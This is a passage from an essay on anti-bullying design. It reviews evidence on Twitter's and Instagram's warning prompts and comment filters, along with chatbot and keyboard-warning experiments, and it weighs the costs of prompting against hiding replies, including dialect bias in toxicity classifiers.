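Users who saw prompts sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies during the experiment than the other group, an average of 5.80 compared with 6.20. The total number of replies did not fall significantly, and the margin of error makes a drop of more than about 1% unlikely. Because this total counts what people actually posted, it is good evidence that the prompts did not silence people in general, but it can't show whether a small group became more hesitant.

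The prompts also had some effect on later behaviour. In the group with prompts, 4.3% fewer people went on to write at least two offensive replies, and 12.9% fewer wrote at least five. Slightly fewer of other users' responses to the prompted replies were offensive (2.9%, against 3.1% without prompts). But people deleted 11% of their replies at the first prompt and a smaller share at each later one. The study lasted six weeks, which is too short to show what effect would remain after a year. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time.

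Before the experiment, labellers checked a sample of replies that would trigger a prompt and judged 95% of them toxic. That is a far higher accuracy than most detection systems discussed so far achieve, but it is probably an overestimate. The labellers saw each reply with the tweet it answered but didn't know how well the two people knew each other, so they might have called a friendly insult toxic.

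Twitter (2021) admitted that the software behind its early prompts often failed to distinguish offensive language from sarcasm and friendly banter. Motherboard reported a different error, in which Twitter's test system flagged the reply "She's a union buster, Keith", about a nominee for a government post, and Twitter said this was a mistake.

The company then changed the system to consider how often two accounts interacted and to recognise reclaimed language better, according to TheWrap. Counting past replies is a simple way to estimate whether two people are friends without reading their private messages. But classmates who bully a girl may follow her and reply to her every day, and a system that counts frequent replies as a sign of friendship would stop warning them.

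### Instagram's warnings and filters

Instagram announced its comment warning in July 2019 to combat bullying. Facebook's *Using thoughtful design to fight bullying on Instagram* explains that the app asked "Are you sure you want to post this?" and gave the writer eight seconds to undo the comment. The designers kept the wording non-judgmental because they could not tell whether someone was insulting a stranger or standing up for their family.

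In 2020 Instagram added a second, stronger warning for people who repeatedly tried to post offensive comments, and in 2021 it began showing that warning on the first attempt. The warning says that Instagram may remove or hide the comment, so it is partly a threat. If people weigh risks as Schauer's theory assumes, a threat should deter more bullies than a polite question does, but also more people who are only joking.

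Instagram has published much less about its results than Twitter. Instagram's *Our Progress on Leading the Fight Against Online Bullying* (2019) calls the early results "promising", and its *Kicking Off National Bullying Prevention Month With New Anti-Bullying Features* (2020) mentions a "meaningful decrease" in negative interactions, but neither gives figures. Tech.co's *Instagram Adds Feature Imploring Users to ‘Be Respectful’* reports the company's finding that people edited or deleted at least 50% of comments after a warning. That is higher than Twitter's 31%, but most of Twitter's edits did not make the reply less offensive. If Instagram's edits were similar, the warnings improved or stopped roughly between a fifth and a half of the comments, depending on how many people deleted theirs.

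In 2020 Instagram also began testing a filter that automatically hid comments similar to ones users had reported, behind a button marked "View Hidden Comments". Readers can see from the button that comments are hidden, which is more honest than a silent limit, but they may not press it. In the first Nextdoor trial, users switched to the unfiltered comments less than 1% of the times they could, so a harmless comment behind such a button would lose most of its readers.

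Secrecy is easier to defend in Restrict, a tool that lets users hide a bully's comments without the bully finding out. Instagram's *Our Commitment to Lead the Fight Against Online Bullying* says that young people were reluctant to block or report bullies because this could make things worse, especially if they knew each other in real life. By October 2020, more than 35 million accounts had used Restrict. Like TikTok's rule, it secretly limits reach to protect a likely target, but the target chooses to use it and the limit applies to the suspected bully. If the target is wrong about someone, that person loses readers only on the target's page.

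### Newer experiments

*Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026) reports an experiment on an independent social network in which reminders of the community's norms slightly reduced the toxicity of posts, which was already low. Because a general reminder isn't about any particular post, it can't wrongly single out a joke.

In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried a much more intensive approach. With the moderators of seven Reddit communities, they invited people whose toxic comments had been removed to talk to a chatbot about their behaviour. Only 12% responded, and 893 took part. Some reflected seriously on what they had written or expressed remorse, yet participants' toxic behaviour in the following month did not differ significantly from that of a control group. The conversations took place between August 2023 and April 2024, so a current model might be more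 persuasive. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a prompt by the remorse people express. People also talked to the chatbot after they had posted, whereas Twitter's prompt appeared while they could still change what they had written.

Warnings can also work in private chats, and only the writer needs to see them. In *Key to Kindness* (Warner, Strohmayer et al., 2024), 575 people used a phone keyboard that warned them about toxic messages in imitations of Twitter and WhatsApp. The warnings reduced toxicity in both, whether they appeared during typing or after the person pressed "send". A 30-second delay mostly annoyed people.

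Even so, participants worried about privacy. Some typed angry messages to vent, never meaning to send them, and a keyboard that checks text during typing scans those too. Warnings during typing worked better when they did not delay the writer, so the more effective design is also the more intrusive one. Checking text only when someone presses "send" would leave out abandoned drafts, such as the jokes that the Arizona pupil deleted from his email.

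### A moment or an audience

A platform can reasonably show a writer a prompt on much weaker evidence than it needs to hide a reply, because a mistaken prompt usually delays the writer by a few seconds, while a mistaken hidden limit takes away their audience. Suppose an abusive reply does 100 units of harm, an unnecessary prompt does 1, and hiding a harmless reply does 50. Suppose a prompt prevents the harm 17% of the time, roughly as on Twitter, and hiding prevents 95% of it. Then a prompt is worthwhile if the chance of abuse is above about 6%, or 1 / (1 + 17), while hiding requires a chance of about 34%, or 50 / (50 + 95).

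A writer who is wrongly prompted can also correct the mistake by pressing "Tweet", but a writer who doesn't know about a hidden limit can't appeal it, so the mistake may last for months. Grüning and Katsaros note that the EU now requires large platforms to give reasons when they demote posts as well as when they remove them. An announced limit can still be unfair, but the writer can contest it.

Prompts can also do harm, however, if most of them are mistaken. The system in the earlier example flags 9,990 harmless messages and 900 abusive ones. If it only warned the writers and 17% of the abusive messages improved or disappeared, it would deal with 153 of them. But if 2% of the people writing harmless messages gave up, about 200 harmless messages would disappear as well. Twitter avoided this by prompting only when its classifier's confidence was fairly high. A school that used prompts as an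 excuse to run a poor classifier would probably suppress more harmless messages than abusive ones.

### Determined bullies and misread writers

A warning prompt works on people who would regret what they wrote. Someone who has planned to humiliate a classmate can send the message anyway, and most prompted replies on Twitter were sent unchanged. The warning may also help a determined bully, who can edit an insult until the warning disappears, learning which spellings the classifier misses.

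Coordinated attacks are harder to stop. If 30 pupils each send a girl one mildly unkind message, none of the messages may score high enough to trigger a prompt, or all 30 pupils may see a prompt and 20 may send their messages anyway. She would still receive 20 or 30 unkind messages. Instagram's Limits feature can hold back such messages from strangers, but not from classmates she has followed for years. Prompts can also reach the wrong person. Katsaros and colleagues point out that someone who replies angrily to abuse may see the prompt as an obstacle to defending themselves. A bullied girl who finally answers back might be the only person in the exchange who receives one.

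Writers whose dialect the software misreads would see these prompts more often. At the false positive rates of 1% and 2% assumed earlier, someone who writes 100 harmless messages a week would see about 50 unnecessary prompts a year if they write in standard English and about 100 if they write in African American English. Each prompt takes only a moment, but some writers would repeatedly see warnings that their ordinary way of talking may offend.

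In *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black American adults about a milder form of correction, by tools such as autocorrect and grammar checkers. Many were hurt when the software underlined words they knew were right. One said the corrections made Black people feel as if they "don't know how to talk properly", and another feared that children would conclude there was only one acceptable way to speak. The sample is small, and none of these tools accused anyone of being abusive, an accusation that would presumably hurt more.

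*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) lists cultural bias in norms of civility among the problems with writing prompts and suggests more diverse training data. Better data would help, but a platform also needs to check how its prompts affect harmless messages. Success is usually measured by the share of people who edit or delete a message after a warning. That share includes both a bully who removes a threat and a Black teenager who rewrites a joke in standard English. To tell them apart, a platform would have to ask people who know the teenager's dialect whether the original message needed changing.
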